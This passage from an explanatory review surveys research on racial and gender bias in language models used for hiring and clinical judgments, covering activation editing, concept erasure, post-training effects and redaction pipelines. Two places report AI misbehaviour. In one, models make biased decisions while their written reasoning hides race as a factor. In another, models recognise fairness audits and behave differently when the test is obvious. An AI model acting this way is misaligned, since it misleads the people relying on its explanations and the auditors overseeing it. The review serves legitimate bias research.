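For the main tests, Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from the information technology field. They changed names and pronouns to suggest that candidates were Black or white and male or female, then asked each model whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

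The instructions worked when the prompt contained little else, and interview rates were nearly equal. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These changes produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking these commercial models for a short explanation first removed the gap, but it came back when the employer was highly selective.

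Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting Meta's statements about diversity, an obvious possible cause, left gaps of similar size.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also found none when they looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. In one pair, the model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because her government experience was transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, whose résumé was otherwise identical, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

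Editing the activations of the four open models reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. The directions used for the edits came from synthetic scenarios, so they were not tailored to the résumés or company descriptions.

The edit also worked when a college was the only clue to race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured graduates of the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the difference. The colleges also differ in prestige and location, but if those had been the main cause, an edit built from race directions probably would not have helped.

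Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, help explain why this worked. They trained probes on conversations in which users stated their race, gender and class, then applied the same probes to users who gave only indirect clues. For the model Magistral, the probes separated typically male from typically female first names almost perfectly. For Qwen3 14B, the gender probe's scores for users' occupations correlated at 0.87 with the share of women in those occupations. If a college, a name and an explicit statement all shift activations in a similar direction, one edit can remove the effect of all three.

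The edit blocks a proxy only when the model infers race from it. If the model has learned to reward or penalise Morehouse graduates directly, the college can still affect the score, as in the earlier screening example.

The edit mostly had little effect on general ability. It lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B also accepted more candidates, 67.0% after the edit compared with 53.5% before it, so an employer using the edited model would interview about a quarter more people, whatever their race. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that seems unlikely to explain all of this 13.5-point rise. Even if the model had favoured Black candidates by 12 points and women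 by another 12, raising everyone else to the level of Black women would have lifted the average by only about 12 points.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor can predict the group better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every group. A linear predictor is one that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

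In the first version of the example, both group averages move to (5, 5), so the condition holds. In the version with unequal standard deviations, they move to (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), so it doesn't. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that subtracting a concept's direction is equivalent to LEACE when activations average zero, vary equally in every direction and have uncorrelated entries. Real activations usually aren't like that, so LEACE rescales them using the full pattern of correlations between entries, removes the concept, and reverses the rescaling.

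Despite this guarantee, a classifier trained on the edited representations can still treat men and women differently. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of short biographies from BERT, an older language model. Logistic regression could then predict a person's gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions from the biographies fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

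One reason this can happen is that LEACE equalises the groups' averages only across the whole population, so gender may still be readable among nurses, for example. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a sensitive attribute is correlated with what a task needs to predict, no edit can hide the attribute from linear readers both overall and within each outcome without also destroying the linear information that the task uses.

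Suppose that 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have managed a team, and that the activation records only this and the applicant's sex. Management experience counts as 1 or 0, so it averages 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. LEACE leaves only a combination of the two in which men lose 0.2, so both groups average 0.4. A man who has managed a team now gets 0.8, while a woman who has gets 1. Erasing sex overall has created a difference between equally experienced men and women, and a score based on this number would fail the swap test.

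He and colleagues found the same problem in chest X-rays. After LEACE, image models' representations still showed which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube. Equalising the averages within each diagnosis avoided most of the loss in diagnostic accuracy. Karvonen and Marks should largely avoid the problem because their directions come from scenarios designed to vary only the people's identities.

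Nonlinear readers are harder to block. For example, an entry might always be 0 for one group and be −1 or +1 equally often for the other. Its average is 0 for both groups, so no linear reader can use it, but its square is always 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. A language model's later layers could compute something similar. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any practical edit could hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without destroying other information.

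### What happens to the words

Karvonen and Marks did not test whether their edited models could still refer to people by race or sex. They report tests only on interview decisions and MMLU questions. They write that they aim to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions "without necessarily erasing" the underlying concepts, but they do not report how much of those concepts remained.

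There are reasons to expect some loss. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered models along the gender direction, the first names that the models predicted for a user shifted from typically male to typically female. The direction therefore affects how the model identifies people. The evidence that it also affects advice is less direct. When a user's stored preferences included sports associated with men, GPT-5 recommended the male-stereotyped job of a pair 82.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for sports associated with women. The researchers could not examine GPT-5's activations. (It also refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", so declining to use the words did not stop it from treating users differently.)

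Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found a single sparse-autoencoder feature that affected both the race a model assigned to patients and its judgment of them. In hospital notes, the feature responded to "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Strengthening it in Gemma-2-2B made the model describe every patient as Black and raised the share it rated as at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, strengthening the corresponding feature raised that share by 80 points. Strengthening features for white patients had little effect on the judgment. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

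Switching this feature off seemed to reduce bias in a simple task. When Gemma-2-2B was asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, it made 88% of them Black with the feature on and 46% with it off. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the figure only to 64%. But the drop to 46% could mean either that the model no longer links cocaine with Black people or that it has become less able to describe anyone as Black. Asking the edited model to write about a Black patient with a broken leg would help distinguish these explanations.

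The ablation did little in more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from hospital notes. Ahsan and Wallace switched off seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. This narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in only two of five tests, by about 10% and 17%. They suspect that information about race is more spread out and more mixed with medical concepts in these tasks. Editing a whole direction at every layer might remove more of this information than editing a few features, but this is a guess, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

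In *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) had three models guess patients' race from indirect hints in clinical notes. They then reversed neurons for the group that each model wrongly favoured. Before the edit, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients Asian. Reversing neurons found from explicit racial terms eliminated the original wrong answers, but reversing those found from countries and languages left some in place.

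The apparent improvement in naming comes from reported corrections for patients whom the models had previously mislabelled. A model that could no longer answer "Asian" would also stop giving that answer for white patients, so the test would need to include Asian patients whom the model had labelled correctly. At the strongest setting, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Unknown" for 63% of patients, so a strong enough intervention evidently does interfere with naming.

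Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested for this loss directly in *GKnow*. They distinguish factual gender, as in the link between "woman" and "she", from stereotyped gender, as in "nurse" and "she". When they switched off the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, the models also became much worse at predicting factual gender. The two kinds of prediction relied on overlapping circuits, which are sets of components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour on their own. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes fully reproduced the model's performance at predicting gender from pronouns.

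Veloso and Schütze add that ordinary bias tests can hide the damage. A model that no longer connects "nurse" with "she" scores better on such a test, even if it also no longer connects "woman" with "she". Their result is hard to reconcile with that of Shan and Mueller, whose edited model still recognised names, but the two teams edited different components and measured different skills. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model will still understand demographic words after such an edit.

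*Dual Debiasing* describes an attempt to protect them. Its method edits the model's weights, using a modified LEACE that leaves alone directions strongly tied to factual gender. To measure the result, the researchers gave models sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". They then estimated how strongly the difference depended on the noun's factual gender and on its stereotype:

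| Model | Reliance on | Before | Edit with ordinary LEACE | Edit protecting factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 |
| | Factual gender | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 |
| | Factual gender | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 |
| | Factual gender | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

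Protecting factual gender kept 60% to 64% of the models' original reliance on it, compared with 47% to 55% for ordinary LEACE. But it also kept more of the stereotype in all three models, so part of the benefit came from editing less. In Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference between a fully male word, such as "king", and a fully female one, such as "queen", fell from 0.67 to 0.42, so the model would still tend towards the right pronoun, but less confidently.

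None of these studies asked an edited model both to judge a person and to refer to that person by group, so it is unknown how Karvonen and Marks's models would handle the folder request. They might do better than the worked example suggests, because a real activation has thousands of entries and the edit removes only one direction for race and one for sex. If the file contains the word "Black", the model might match it to the same word in the recruiter's question without using the race direction. Choosing "she" for an applicant whose sex is clear only from her first name would be a harder test.

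A model that relies on a concept to choose its words will write worse when that concept is erased. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the average error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Erasing gender should do less damage, because English speakers use gender in pronouns and need it much less often than parts of speech.

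### Editing only the decision

An engineer could try to preserve the model's use of demographic terms by applying the edit in fewer places. Limiting it to particular layers is the least promising way. *Dual Debiasing* edited only 9 to 12 layers, starting about two-thirds of the way through the model, and more than a third of the reliance on factual gender still disappeared. Late layers help produce every word the model writes, whether "Yes" or "she". Editing earlier layers would be no safer if the model reads a name there and passes the information on for both judging people and choosing words.

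Editing activations only at particular word positions seems better. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) edited one layer at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer "Yes" or "No". They tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on invented university and job applications with names that suggested a race. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names. Telling it not to discriminate made the bias worse, and some stronger instructions made it reject everyone.

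Nguyen and Tan looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that carry the influence of race on the decision. They trained it so that copying one applicant's values along these directions into another applicant's activation would change the decision as if the two had exchanged names. In Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of a possible 2,048 directions and predicted the effect of such an exchange in up to 85% of cases. To remove bias, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races.

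Their bias score measures how much the decision on the same application varies across names from four racial groups, and it runs from 0 (no variation) to 50. The edit cut Gemma's score from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions (a 57.5% reduction) and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring (37.9%). As with the Gemma-3 models, keeping a typical value was important, because deleting the subspace instead of averaging it made the model reject every job applicant.

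The subspace transferred poorly between prompts. One trained on admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but when Nguyen and Tan presented the admissions details as a bulleted list, editing with that subspace lowered the acceptance rate by 37 points, to nearly zero. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit worked no better than averaging the entire activation across applicants. This suggests the edit may work poorly for the recruiter's assistant, whose prompts would often include group terms as well as names.

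Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred much better, from synthetic scenarios to real résumés and from names to colleges. This may be because they used larger models, or because they edited every layer and position. They also used a simple difference of averages, whereas a trained set of 500 directions may have fit details of one prompt. No experiment has tested which of these explanations is right.

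If the method is reliable because it edits every position, it conflicts directly with preserving the model's ability to use demographic terms. Nguyen and Tan's edit left race intact at the applicant's name, so the model could in principle still use it to write about her. But the layers after the edit can also draw on information at the name and bring race back into the decision, which may account for some of the remaining bias. Nguyen and Tan tested only yes-or-no answers, so their results don't show whether the model could still describe people in demographic terms.

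An operator can avoid this conflict by applying the edit to some calls to the model and not others. Karvonen and Marks's edit doesn't alter the model's weights, so the operator can switch it on and off. For the folder request, the software could send the application to the edited model and ask only for a score, then ask the unedited model whose folder was left behind. The unedited model would name people exactly as well as before. Models often save time by storing activations from text they have already read. The software would have to recompute these for the second call, because the stored ones would still reflect the edit.

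None of these teams tested such an arrangement. Its weak point is sorting requests. The question about a scholarship for Black students, for example, should go to the unedited model. Ahsan and Wallace likewise chose not to make race irrelevant to every medical prediction, because ignoring it can hide clinically useful information, and other researchers have reduced bias by strengthening a model's awareness of race. Other requests call for description and assessment in the same paragraph, such as a recruiter's request for "a short note on the Black woman we saw on Tuesday", and the software would have to separate the two before deciding where to apply the edit.

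## How training changes what a model says about groups and what it decides

Editing activations alters a model that someone else has already trained. The companies that build models shape their behaviour mostly through post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Then, in preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers often call the whole process alignment.

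Post-training can affect speech and decisions differently because raters can spot a stereotyped statement in a single answer, but need to compare two answers to spot a biased decision. They rarely see both answers. For example, a rater can mark down an answer that says women are bad at managing people. But if the model gives a woman's application 6 out of 10, the rater can't tell whether a man with the same application would have got 7. Feedback may therefore correct a model's explicit bias, meaning what it states about groups when asked, and miss its implicit bias, which appears in associations or decisions when nobody has asked for such a statement. Feedback on statements may also change decisions by accident, because the same weights produce both.

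### Dialect judgments before and after human feedback

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English or standard American English. The models had to complete sentences such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be". In one version, each of 2,019 tweets had a translation into the other dialect, so the two texts meant the same thing. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers compared how likely each adjective on a list was to follow, depending on the tweet's dialect.

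GPT-2 and two other early models linked African American English most strongly with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These adjectives came from surveys that have asked Americans about ethnic stereotypes since 1933, and the models' associations were more negative than any the surveys had recorded from people. But when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the strongest adjectives were all positive.

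Dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When sentencing murderers, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. No court would decide this way, so the results show that dialect influenced the models but don't measure how much it would matter in a real trial.

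To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which had it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives that the models gave for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a statistically insignificant change. The gap between the two grew from about 1.4 to 2.1 points, almost entirely because the statements improved. So feedback widened the discrepancy, as the researchers say, but there is no good evidence that it made the dialect judgments worse. They point out that common feedback datasets contained no examples teaching models to treat the two dialects equally. (OpenAI changed other things between the two models as well, so the comparison isn't a clean test of feedback.)

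These models are now several years old. In the newer models that Tonneau and colleagues tested, dialect changed the advice by a few per cent, although giving advice is a very different task from sentencing someone.

### Rejecting a stereotype and still using it

By 2024, GPT-4 did very well on ordinary bias tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to say which of two people had done something, it declined to guess 98% of the time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a different kind of test from psychology, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, "science" shares a key with "male" and then with "female". Language models have no comparable reaction times, so the researchers had them label each word in a list with one of two groups.

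A model that labels every career word "Ben" and every family word "Julia" gets the maximum score, calculated as

1 (share of career words labelled "Ben") + 1 (share of family words labelled "Julia") − 1 = 1.

The reverse scores −1, and an even division scores 0. Bai and colleagues tested eight aligned models and found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one answer, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

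They also tested decisions by having a model write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, although when asked, it disagreed that women are bad at managing. It was also more likely to suggest a secretarial job for a Black candidate and an executive job for a white one. The models refused about 20% of the decision questions but none of the word lists, so the word lists did not trigger whatever safeguards the models had learned.

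The decisions were less biased than the associations, and the test was designed to bring bias out by making the model divide two workshops between two people. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports that such relative choices reveal more bias than judgments about one person at a time. It also reports that word associations predict decisions, but the researchers tested this with both tasks in the same prompt. A model that had just paired Julia with "wedding" might have made its decision simply to be consistent with that pairing.

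Psychologists disagree about what the association test measures, even in people. Apsel and Jones (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that some psychologists think it detects hidden attitudes, while others think it reflects which ideas people have often met together. The second reading suits language models, since they learn from which words occur together. A high score could then mean that a model has learned a stereotype without using it to judge anyone, much as Devine's low-prejudice students could list stereotypes that they rejected.

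Apsel and Jones ran fifteen of these tests with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning cut the average score from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default. Reasoning made almost no difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over the models, it helped most with the link between race and guilt and least with words for skin tone, such as "dark" and "light". Apsel and Jones suggest that models may not treat the skin-tone words as describing people because such words have many other uses, but "black" and "white" also have many other uses.

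### "Black" as a race and "black" as a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined this ambiguity in Meta's Llama 3 models. In each implicit prompt, they gave a model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told it to label one "black" and the other "white". In the matching explicit prompt, they asked whether the model agreed that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". Other pairs contrasted pleasant words with unpleasant ones, and innocence with guilt.

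In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment cut agreement with the stereotyped statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But the share of word pairs in which the model assigned the negative word to "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Sun and colleagues propose that aligned models fail to register that "black" could refer to race when the context is ambiguous, so the safeguards they learned in training aren't triggered.

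They tested this on the 8-billion-parameter version with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on a word-pairing prompt and save its activation at "black" or "white".
2. Ask the model what a placeholder word refers to, race or colour, and record the probability of each answer.
3. Ask again, but replace the activation at the placeholder with the saved one.
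4. Subtract the change in the probability of "race" from the change in the probability of "colour".

If the saved activation raises "colour" by 10 percentage points and lowers "race" by 9, the score is 0.19. A positive score means that the model represents the word more as a colour than as a race, and a negative score means the opposite. Sun and colleagues averaged the scores over layers and compared the plain prompts with two variants. One told the model to consider black and white purely as colours, and the other replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake.

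| Labels in the word-pairing prompt | Bad word goes to "black" or the Black name (aligned 70B) | Patching score, aligned 8B | Patching score, base 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 91.4% | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same, "purely as colours" | 93.6% | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Typically Black and white names | 38.5% | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, the plain words score almost the same as colours and very differently from names, which is good evidence that the model processes "black" as a colour in these prompts.

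The evidence that alignment caused this reading is weaker. The base model scores close to zero in every row, even for names that could hardly refer to a colour, so the test may show only that a base model is bad at answering the question about race and colour, not that it represents both meanings. Sun and colleagues also had the models describe their own activations in words, and the aligned model's descriptions mentioned race about 74% less often than the base model's. This supports their account but has a similar weakness, because alignment changes how a model describes things as well as what it represents.

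To make the aligned 8B model more aware of race, the researchers saved its activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the word-pairing prompts. This lowered the share of stereotyped pairs from 97.3% to 71.2%. It worked best in early layers, particularly layers 5 to 14 of 32, and did little after layer 18, presumably because the word's meaning was already fixed by then.

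Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial, the model gave stereotyped pairs only 42.4% of the time. But many of the training answers were about discrimination, such as unequal treatment at work, so the model may have learned to talk about unfairness as well as to notice race. When the researchers trained all the layers, the model failed to give a definite answer to 16.8% of the prompts in a follow-up test, up from 0.7%. Training only the early layers kept this to 3.7%.

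### How far the association is racial

If the model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "grenade" may be weak evidence of how it judges Black people. English uses black for mourning and villainy, and many weapons are black. The results with names, which clearly refer to people, support this reading. The aligned 70B model gave the negative word to the Black name 38.5% of the time, less often than to the white name, so the 91.4% result did not carry over to typically Black names.

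Sun and colleagues reply that they count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. This is a reasonable standard for judging what a model writes. A Black reader who sees "black – guilty" in an assistant's answer has a legitimate complaint, and learning that "black" referred to the colour may not help much. But for judging a decision about an applicant, the results with names are more relevant, and they show no bias against Black people.

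Part of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% may also come from alignment making the model better at following instructions. Suppose a model pairs words by association on some prompts and guesses on the rest. If it used the association on 28% of prompts, it would score 64%, because half of its guesses would match the association by chance. If it used the association on 83%, it would score 91%. Alignment could produce that change by teaching the model to do the task consistently, without strengthening the association.

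The 70B model rejected the stereotyped statements, but the aligned 8B model, which was used for the patching and the interventions, agreed with them 61.1% of the time. Its safeguards therefore often failed even when the question was explicit. Inserting the racial meaning of "black" still reduced the stereotyped pairs, so recognising race evidently had some effect in that model. We can only guess whether it did so by activating a safeguard.

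### Hiring after post-training

Hiring experiments avoid the problem of colour because an applicant is plainly a person. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models, 20 of them post-trained, on applications for 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the applicant's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability. Each model had to choose between two résumés with different qualifications 70,800 times.

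Wang and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute changed the log-odds of being chosen, with the other attributes held constant. For post-trained models, being female raised the log-odds by 0.119, which multiplies the odds by 1.13 (e^0.119). Between a woman and an otherwise identical man, the models would therefore pick the woman about 53 times in 100. They favoured Black candidates over white ones by 8% and chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. By contrast, in the experiments that the researchers use for comparison, human employers responded positively to Black applicants 32% less often and to disabled applicants 41% less often.

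To isolate post-training, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their own base versions. The last two columns below divide each effect by the effect of one more year of education:

| | Log-odds, base | Log-odds, post-trained | Growth | In years of education, base | In years of education, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 5.0 times | 1.2 | 1.3 |
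| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 5.1 times | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| One year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 4.5 times | | |

Post-training multiplied the effects of group membership, but it also multiplied the effects of education, experience, grades and skills by 3.4 to 4.5. These effects are measured in log-odds, which show an attribute's influence relative to the randomness in the choices. The base models chose almost at random, so every attribute had little effect. A model that learns to read résumés properly will respond more strongly to everything in them, even if the relative weights stay the same.

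Relative to the effect of education, the advantages for women and Black candidates hardly changed, and the disability penalty fell by almost half. The base figures are small and uncertain, so these ratios are rough. Still, they count against the idea that post-training mainly taught the models new preferences about groups. The effects can nonetheless do harm, because a disabled applicant loses more chances to a model that consistently penalizes disability than to one that mostly guesses. The consistent model will also fail the swap test more often.

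Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled candidates do worst because the training data contains fewer arguments for their equal standing. They examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. Disability came up almost as often as race or gender, but examples that included arguments for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. The explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody retrained the model with more examples about disability. It also has to account for the preference that the base models already had for candidates without a disability.

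In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) made a similar comparison with ten other pairs of models, using names to signal race and gender and graduation years to signal age. Qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. Demographics explained 1.5% before and 1.6% after. On this measure, post-training made the models' choices depend more on qualifications and hardly changed the overall role of group membership.

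Age was the exception. Post-training lowered older applicants' chances of selection by a further 3.6 percentage points on average, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. The shifts for race and gender were smaller and came largely from a few models. Post-training almost removed a bias from the decisions of two of these, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, which had penalised Black names by about 7 points as base models. In Olmo 3, the age penalty rose from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in later stages. The weight on qualifications also rose most during fine-tuning.

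### When the audit matters as much as race

A more recent audit found much smaller differences between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, applications for jobs and loans and descriptions of emergency patients. The applications differed only in the person's name. The models rated them from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the acceptance rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

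The format of the test also affected the rankings. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of any demographic group was 0.049, though the uncertainty is too large to say which is really bigger. When the four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models always ranked them equal, as they did when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described both kinds of request as tests of fairness 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the researchers gave the candidates different qualifications. An audit with identical résumés may therefore measure how a model behaves when the test is obvious.

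Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in one of their side experiments. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 standard deviations, but the Black names in that experiment had appeared on weaker applications. When the researchers compared applications of similar strength, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. The 8% advantage for Black candidates is roughly 0.05 standard deviations. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran found an advantage of 0.04 in the ratings, which was not statistically significant after their correction. Their ranking test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.07 or more. They also used names where Wang and colleagues stated each person's group, allowed ties, and didn't test disability or age. Their prompts were short, and Karvonen and Marks found gaps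 of up to 12 points after adding realistic details about the employer. For race and gender, these studies suggest that current models often show small effects in favour of women and Black candidates, and that the wording of the task can hide or enlarge them.

### What training on words does to decisions

Post-training changes what models say about groups. It also changes their decisions, but none of these experiments shows that training on statements about groups caused that change. A company's post-training also covers coding, mathematics and following instructions, any of which could make a model respond more strongly to a résumé. A proper test would train two copies of one base model, leave the examples about groups out of one, and run the swap test on both. Sun and colleagues came closest. Training on their 431 examples changed how a model paired words, but they didn't test the model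 on applicants. Counterfactual reflection training changed behaviour using only words, but it was tested on honesty.

There is an apparent conflict between Sun and colleagues, who reduced bias by making a model more aware of race, and Karvonen and Marks, who reduced it by removing race from the activations. The two results fit together if group information can reach an answer in two ways. Let s be the effect of a surface cue, such as the word "black" or a dialect, when the model doesn't connect it with a group. Let r be how strongly the model represents the group, from 0 to 1, and c the effect of that representation on the answer. The total bias is

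B = s + c·r.

In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the bias seems to have come mostly from the model's representation of race, so s was small and c was positive, in favour of Black candidates. If s = 0 and c = 0.3, removing the representation lowers B from 0.3 to 0. In the word pairs, the bad associations came from the colour "black", and recognising race counteracted them. If s = −0.6 and c = 0.4, increasing r from 0 to 1 raises B from −0.6 to −0.2.

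In the second case, removing group information could make a model's decisions more prejudiced. If the model has learned to correct for a prejudice only when it recognises the group, erasing the group removes the correction and leaves the prejudice. For example, a model might penalise an applicant for using African American English but treat her more favourably once it recognises that she is Black. None of these studies tested that combination, though an experimenter could do so by changing the dialect and the stated race separately.

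Adding awareness is no safer as a general method, because the correction has to be exactly the right size. With s = −0.3, a correction of 0.3 makes B zero, but a correction of 0.4 gives Black applicants an advantage of 0.1. A model has little chance of learning the right size from feedback on single answers.

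## Hiding group information from the part that decides

Editing a model's activations and retraining it both leave the applicant's race and sex in the text it reads, so neither method can guarantee that its decision doesn't depend on them. Blinding can, because it removes them from the text, but an assistant that never receives the words "Black woman" can't carry out a request to find the Black woman's folder.

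The simplest solution is to split the work between a speaker, which reads the full file and talks to the recruiter, and a decider, which reads a redacted copy and returns a score. Both can run on the same language model, as long as the decider starts afresh and sees none of the speaker's conversation.

### The folder request with two components

Suppose the folder that the Black woman left behind on Tuesday belongs to Denise Carter. The system could handle the recruiter's two questions like this:

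1. The speaker searches Tuesday's files for a Black woman and finds Carter's.
2. A redaction program replaces her name with a placeholder, removes other signs of her race and sex, and records the replacements in a table that the decider can't see.
3. The decider compares the redacted file with the job description and returns "[Applicant 3]: 7 out of 10".
4. The program looks up [Applicant 3] in the table. The speaker tells the recruiter that the folder is Denise Carter's and that her score is high enough for the second round.

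| Original file | Decider's copy | What the speaker can use |
|---|---|---|
| Denise Carter | [Applicant 3] | Denise Carter |
| she, her | they, their | she, her |
| "Black woman, arrived early" (receptionist's note) | "arrived early" | The whole note |
| Eight years in payroll | Eight years in payroll | Eight years in payroll |

A placeholder identifies a person without describing her, and the table lets the speaker restore the description afterwards. In the earlier notation, the speaker produces u from g and x, while the decider produces d from x alone. The decision therefore passes the swap test for everything the program removed.

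California already uses a version of this arrangement with human prosecutors. State law requires them to make their first charging decision from police reports with names, explicit mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) built bc2, a program that redacts the reports using GPT-4.1, and tested it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. Prosecutors used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

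The program, bc2, has to distinguish the name "Will" from the verb, and a Black suspect from a black car. It keeps a roster of the people it has replaced, so that the same person is labeled [Victim 3] in every document. In tests on reports from across the United States, bc2 removed everything the law requires from 96.7% of the narratives. The measure is strict because one missed name in a long report counts as a failure. The result shows that redaction can work at scale, but not how it affects charging decisions.

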